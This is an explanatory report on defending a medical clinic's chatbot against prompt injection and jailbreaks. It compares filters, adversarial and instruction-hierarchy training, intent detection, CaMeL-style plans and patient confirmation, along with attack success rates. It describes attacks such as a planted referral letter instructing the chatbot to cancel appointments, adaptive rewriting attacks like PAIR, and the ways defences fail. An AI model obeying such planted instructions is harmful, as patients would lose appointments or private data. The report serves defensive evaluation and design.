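Attackers can study a public chatbot and keep sending messages until something works, so the clinic should assume that they will learn about any defence it adds. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Testers should also report the attacker's limits, such as the number of attempts allowed, and count the honest requests that the defence wrongly refuses.

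The budget matters because even a small failure rate adds up over many attempts, and an adaptive attacker can also learn from each reply.

Wrongly refused requests matter because most messages are honest. If the clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, five of them attacks, a filter that blocks 90% of attacks and 2% of honest messages will, on an average day, block four or five attacks and about 20 honest messages from patients.

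*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests because they often lacked adaptive attacks and good measures of usefulness. Some tried only one injected instruction, so a model could pass by learning to ignore that instruction. Others compared a defended model's answers only with those of another model, which can hide that both are poor.

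### Defences for intent classifiers

Input normalisation converts a message to a standard form before it reaches the classifier. The clinic's program could delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters, put everything in lower case and correct misspellings. This would undo many of the character changes that got spam past phone filters. It wouldn't affect "drop my booking", because every word is spelled correctly.

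Normalisation can also damage messages from honest users. A spellchecker might change Dr Shaw to Dr Shah, and replacing every Cyrillic letter would garble a message in Russian. An attacker who knows which spellchecker the clinic uses can look for misspellings that it corrects to the wrong word.

Language models can correct errors too. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) used deliberately altered inputs to develop prompts that make a model correct errors before it answers. It reports large gains on arithmetic, common-sense and logic problems, which are not much like chatbot requests. The choice of model may matter as much as the correction. When Ganesh and colleagues added typing errors to requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points of accuracy, while the other competitive models lost 6.9 to 26. They used only one random set of errors, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

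Adversarial training exposes the classifier to harmful changes while it learns. The usual objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + η, y) ]

Here x is a training message in the form of numbers, y is its correct label, θ are the model's parameters, and L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The inner maximum finds the change η, no larger than ε, that increases the loss most. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even after that change.

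In *Balanced Joint Adversarial Training for Robust Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, Cao, Xiong and colleagues (2020) applied this to a model that finds the intent and slots together. They approximated the maximum with one gradient calculation per step, because computing it exactly is impractical. They trained on the original and altered messages together, and added a term to stop the changes from affecting slots much more than intents, or the reverse. The table shows whole-request accuracy on ordinary messages.

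| Model | ATIS, before | ATIS, after | SNIPS, before | SNIPS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 84.1% |
| BERT-base | 88.6% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| BERT-large | 88.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 93.2% |

The method helped the small network considerably but made little difference to BERT. On messages with random spelling errors, BERT's slot F1 on ATIS still fell by 18.9%, compared with 20.8% without the extra training. Because the errors were random, the results provide little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who chooses the most damaging ones. The small numerical changes used in training also don't correspond to real rewordings.

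Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, used real sentences instead. They paraphrased requests about alarms and weather by translating them into Spanish or Czech and back, and by using a noisy neural network. For the test, they kept paraphrases that changed the original model's choice of intent, and people corrected the labels.

| Training | Ordinary requests | Selected paraphrases |
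|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.1% | 29.2% |
| With paraphrases added | 86.4% | 40.3% |
| With paraphrases and a penalty for inconsistent answers | 83.6% | 41.3% |

The penalty for answering a sentence and its paraphrase differently raised accuracy by one point on the paraphrases but lowered it by 2.8 points on ordinary requests. The full method has higher overall accuracy than the original model only if more than about 22% of requests are as difficult as the selected paraphrases. With added paraphrases alone, the threshold is about 6%.

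Even these gains may overstate the protection. The researchers had picked the paraphrases because they confused the original model, and nobody searched for new ones to confuse the retrained model. In other studies, new attacks on retrained systems, such as the dialogue tracker TripPy, still caused errors.

A classifier can also reject messages that fit none of its intents. The clinic could train it on examples of irrelevant requests, or have it reject any message it classifies with low confidence. This would block some gibberish and some attempts to use the classifier for another task. It wouldn't reliably stop a reworded cancellation, which is within the chatbot's scope and may get a wrong label with high confidence. A stricter confidence threshold would also reject more ordinary requests that patients phrase unusually.

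Certified robustness offers a mathematical proof that no change from a defined set can alter the classifier's answer. Take a very simple classifier that adds up a contribution from each word to decide between "cancel" and "book". The smallest possible lead for "cancel" is then

lowest lead = sum, over all words, of the lowest contribution from the word or any allowed synonym

Suppose "cancel" contributes 2.0 and its worst synonym 0.9, "appointment" contributes 0.4 and its worst synonym −0.3, and the remaining words together contribute 0.1, or −0.2 at worst. The original lead is 2.5, and no combination of swaps can reduce it below 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. The earlier message has six replaceable words with 50 synonyms each, so checking 306 contributions covers all 17 billion versions.

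In a neural network the words interact, so the program has to calculate bounds on what each layer could produce. These bounds are often loose, so some messages fail the check even though no allowed swap would change their label. The proof covers only the listed changes, so it doesn't apply if the attacker adds "if you can", reorders the sentence or uses a synonym that isn't on the list. It also can't show that the original label was correct.

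### Training a language model to resist

Jia and colleagues and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) both report that language model defences with low published attack success rates have often failed under adaptive testing. These defences can still help, but the clinic shouldn't assume that a determined attacker would succeed as rarely as the published figures suggest.

The cheapest defence is to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them, which adds only a few tokens to the clinic's prompts. But the model can still follow those instructions, just as it can ignore role labels. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, points out that developers generally designed and tested such methods against fixed sets of handwritten attacks.

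Providers also train models to follow the ranking of message roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, defines the ranking as a process of elimination that starts with every possible reply and takes the messages in order of priority. Each message narrows the set to the replies that satisfy it. If no replies would remain, the model ignores the conflicting instruction. At the clinic, the model should answer in Spanish if a patient asks, because that is compatible with the developer's rules, but it should ignore a request for a stranger's test results, which conflicts with them.

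The training works as follows:

1. A language model writes a simple task with a high-priority rule, for example that the reply must never contain a certain PIN. It also writes a short program that checks whether a reply obeys the rule.
2. A second model, the attacker, writes a lower-priority message to make the model in training break the rule.
3. The attacker tests its message, sees the result and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts.
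4. The model in training answers the final version several times. Reinforcement learning rewards the replies that pass the check.

Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that isn't secret. The model fails these if it refuses, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. The table shows the effect on GPT-5-Mini.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
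| Resistance to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Average over 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Correct handling of conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests fulfilled, in a test from outside the training data | 91% | 90% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

The first row is the most relevant, because people adapted their attacks to the model. Their success rate fell by about two-thirds but was still almost 12%. The main drawback was a drop in the quality of ordinary conversation. The training tasks also had rules that a short program can check, whereas the clinic may have rules that need judgement, such as when to waive a fee.

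Other researchers have tried variations of this idea. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained models to reason about the ranking before replying and reduced attack success by up to 20 percentage points. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five priority levels and reports fewer needless refusals than comparable training methods. However, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the ranking in commercial models as brittle in recent evaluations.

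### Working out what the user is trying to achieve

Two further methods make the model state the user's purpose before it replies. Their developers call this "intent", meaning whether the user wants something harmful rather than which task the message asks for.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) introduced Intent-FT in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on 100 disguised harmful requests and at least 500 harmless ones, each with a written explanation of what the user wanted. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded before and after this training, tested on 100 harmful requests. In the first attack, PAIR, another language model rewrites the request, with up to three attempts in this test. The second optimises the request over up to 200 steps, and the third uses a handwritten template.

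| Model | PAIR | Optimised request | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% → 19% | 90% → 7% | 49% → 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% → 22% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% → 40% | 63% → 0% | 86% → 0% |

These reductions are large, but the scoring exaggerates them. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the maximum harmfulness score of 10. When the optimised request was used on Qwen, the average score was 7.5, so the replies that didn't count as successes still averaged about 5. The first two attacks adjusted their wording to the defended model, but Yeo and colleagues didn't design a new attack around Intent-FT. An attacker with the model's files could also still get harmful answers in many cases by altering the model's internal numbers.

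After Intent-FT, the Llama and GPT models less often refused harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on three sets of reasoning questions changed by less than two points, but Llama lost 4.8 points on one of them.

A single message may not reveal the user's purpose. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) describes a method that estimates it again at every turn. The language model writes several guesses about what the user wants. A small trained scorer, called a critic, rates how well the conversation is likely to go if the model acts on each guess. The method then picks one guess at random, favouring those with higher ratings. The model writes several replies based on that guess, and a second critic helps pick one. The language model itself needs no retraining.

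Belaire and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations, including some based on questions to a clinical assistant. With GPT-5.4-mini, the chatbot resisted 75.5% of attacks in the clinical test, up from 45.9%, but completed 96.2% of honest requests, down from 99.0%. That would mean about 28 more failures in every 1,000 honest conversations, though the measurements vary too much to be sure of the exact number. Writing several guesses and replies at each turn also makes the chatbot slower and more expensive. The simulated attackers escalated their requests gradually but had no instructions for defeating the critics, and about a quarter of their attacks still succeeded.

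Both methods target jailbreaks, so they would do less to protect the clinic's own rules, such as its cancellation fee.

### Checking actions instead of purposes

A model can also learn to check whether each action serves the user's request. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system from three universities that trains models to do this. PIPETTE generates practice attacks with a program that it rewards for finding new techniques instead of rewording old ones.

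The researchers found that training a model on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. They trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. New attacks hijacked the first copy in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in up to 11. The difference could be due to chance in a test this small, but three of the four comparisons went the same way. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks.

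On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for AI agents, ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. Without an attack, one trained agent completed 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before training, so its protection didn't come from refusing to act.

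### Filters on input and output

An input filter checks a text for injected instructions before the model reads it. If it rejects the whole document, the patient loses the useful part too. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent behind it completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks. At the clinic, an attacker could plant suspicious text in a referral letter so that the filter keeps the chatbot from reading it.

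*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was an output filter, which uses ordinary application code to check the reply before the user sees it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

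That result is strong evidence for secrets the developer can list in advance, such as a password, but much weaker evidence for information with no fixed form. A program can search a reply for a known code, but it can't easily recognise every hint about a patient's diagnosis. It also can't undo a cancellation the model has already made.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The clinic can also follow David C's advice to limit the damage a fooled model can do. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. Besides checking the login in the results tool, the clinic would give the chatbot an email tool only if the chatbot needs to send email.

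Permissions that are too broad give little protection. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports on attacks described by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. Lists of approved commands made these attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. The clinic has the same problem with cancellations, because patients are allowed to make them.

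CaMeL, a design from 2025, addresses this by separating the instructions from the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's chatbot to read a referral letter and book the scan it recommends:

1. A privileged language model sees the patient's request but not the letter. It writes a plan to fetch the letter, find the type of scan and book it.
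2. A quarantined language model reads the letter and returns the type of scan. It can't use any tools.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the program checks the clinic's rules. For example, a letter may supply the type of scan but not the patient number.

If the letter contains an instruction to cancel the patient's other appointments, they stay in place because the plan has no cancellation step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while performing comparably on the tasks.

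An attacker can still influence the values the plan uses. A false letter could name the wrong scan, and the program would book it if the rules allowed that type of scan. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't stop a dishonest patient from asking for something forbidden. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow.

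The main drawback is less flexibility. A patient's request to "do whatever the letter says" won't work, because the privileged model would have to plan the steps without reading the letter. Somebody at the clinic also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

A simpler precaution is to ask the patient to confirm any important action. The application should write the question itself, using the appointment's date and doctor from the database, because a manipulated model might describe the action wrongly. Too many questions would annoy patients and teach them to agree without reading, so the clinic should ask for confirmation before cancelling an appointment but not before giving its opening hours.

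The table compares these measures, assuming that the application's code works correctly.

| Measure | Stops a planted letter from cancelling appointments? | Stops a patient from getting someone else's results? | Cost to honest patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login check in every tool | No, because the victim may cancel | Yes | Carers need separate permission to act for relatives |
| No cancellations in a conversation that includes an outside document | Yes | No | Reading a letter and cancelling take two conversations |
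| Fixed plan, as in CaMeL | Yes, if the patient didn't ask to cancel anything | No | The chatbot can't follow open-ended instructions in a document |
| Confirmation by the patient | Yes, if the patient reads the question | No, because the attacker would confirm | One more step for each cancellation |

The login check and the confirmation together defend against both attacks and cost little, so they are a sensible place for a small clinic to start. But neither stops the chatbot from giving a patient false information from a planted letter.

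### How far prompt injection remains unsolved

In June 2026, Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, because language models still can't reliably enforce different privileges for different parts of their input. He also discussed Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three risky properties in a session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because some attacks need only two of these properties. The planted letter at the clinic is an example, since cancelling an appointment requires no outside communication.

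Developers have nevertheless reported better results. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced a model trained to find attacks automatically, partly because OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. These are OpenAI's figures for its own model, reported second-hand, and they would still mean that nearly three in every hundred indirect injections succeeded.

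Independent tests show that defences have improved, but unevenly across models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which each attacker had up to 15 attempts. Injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and takes its attacks from public competitions. The attacks therefore may not be tailored to each new model, and someone who studied one model for weeks might succeed more often.

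Fogel's view is compatible with these measurements because he is talking about a guarantee, while the tests measure how often attacks succeed. For the clinic, choosing the best model in Gray Swan's test over the worst could greatly reduce how often a planted letter works. But even at a 2.3% success rate, someone who attacked 1,000 patients' conversations with the same persistence would succeed about 23 times. The application's code determines whether those 23 patients lose their appointments or only see an unexpected confirmation question.
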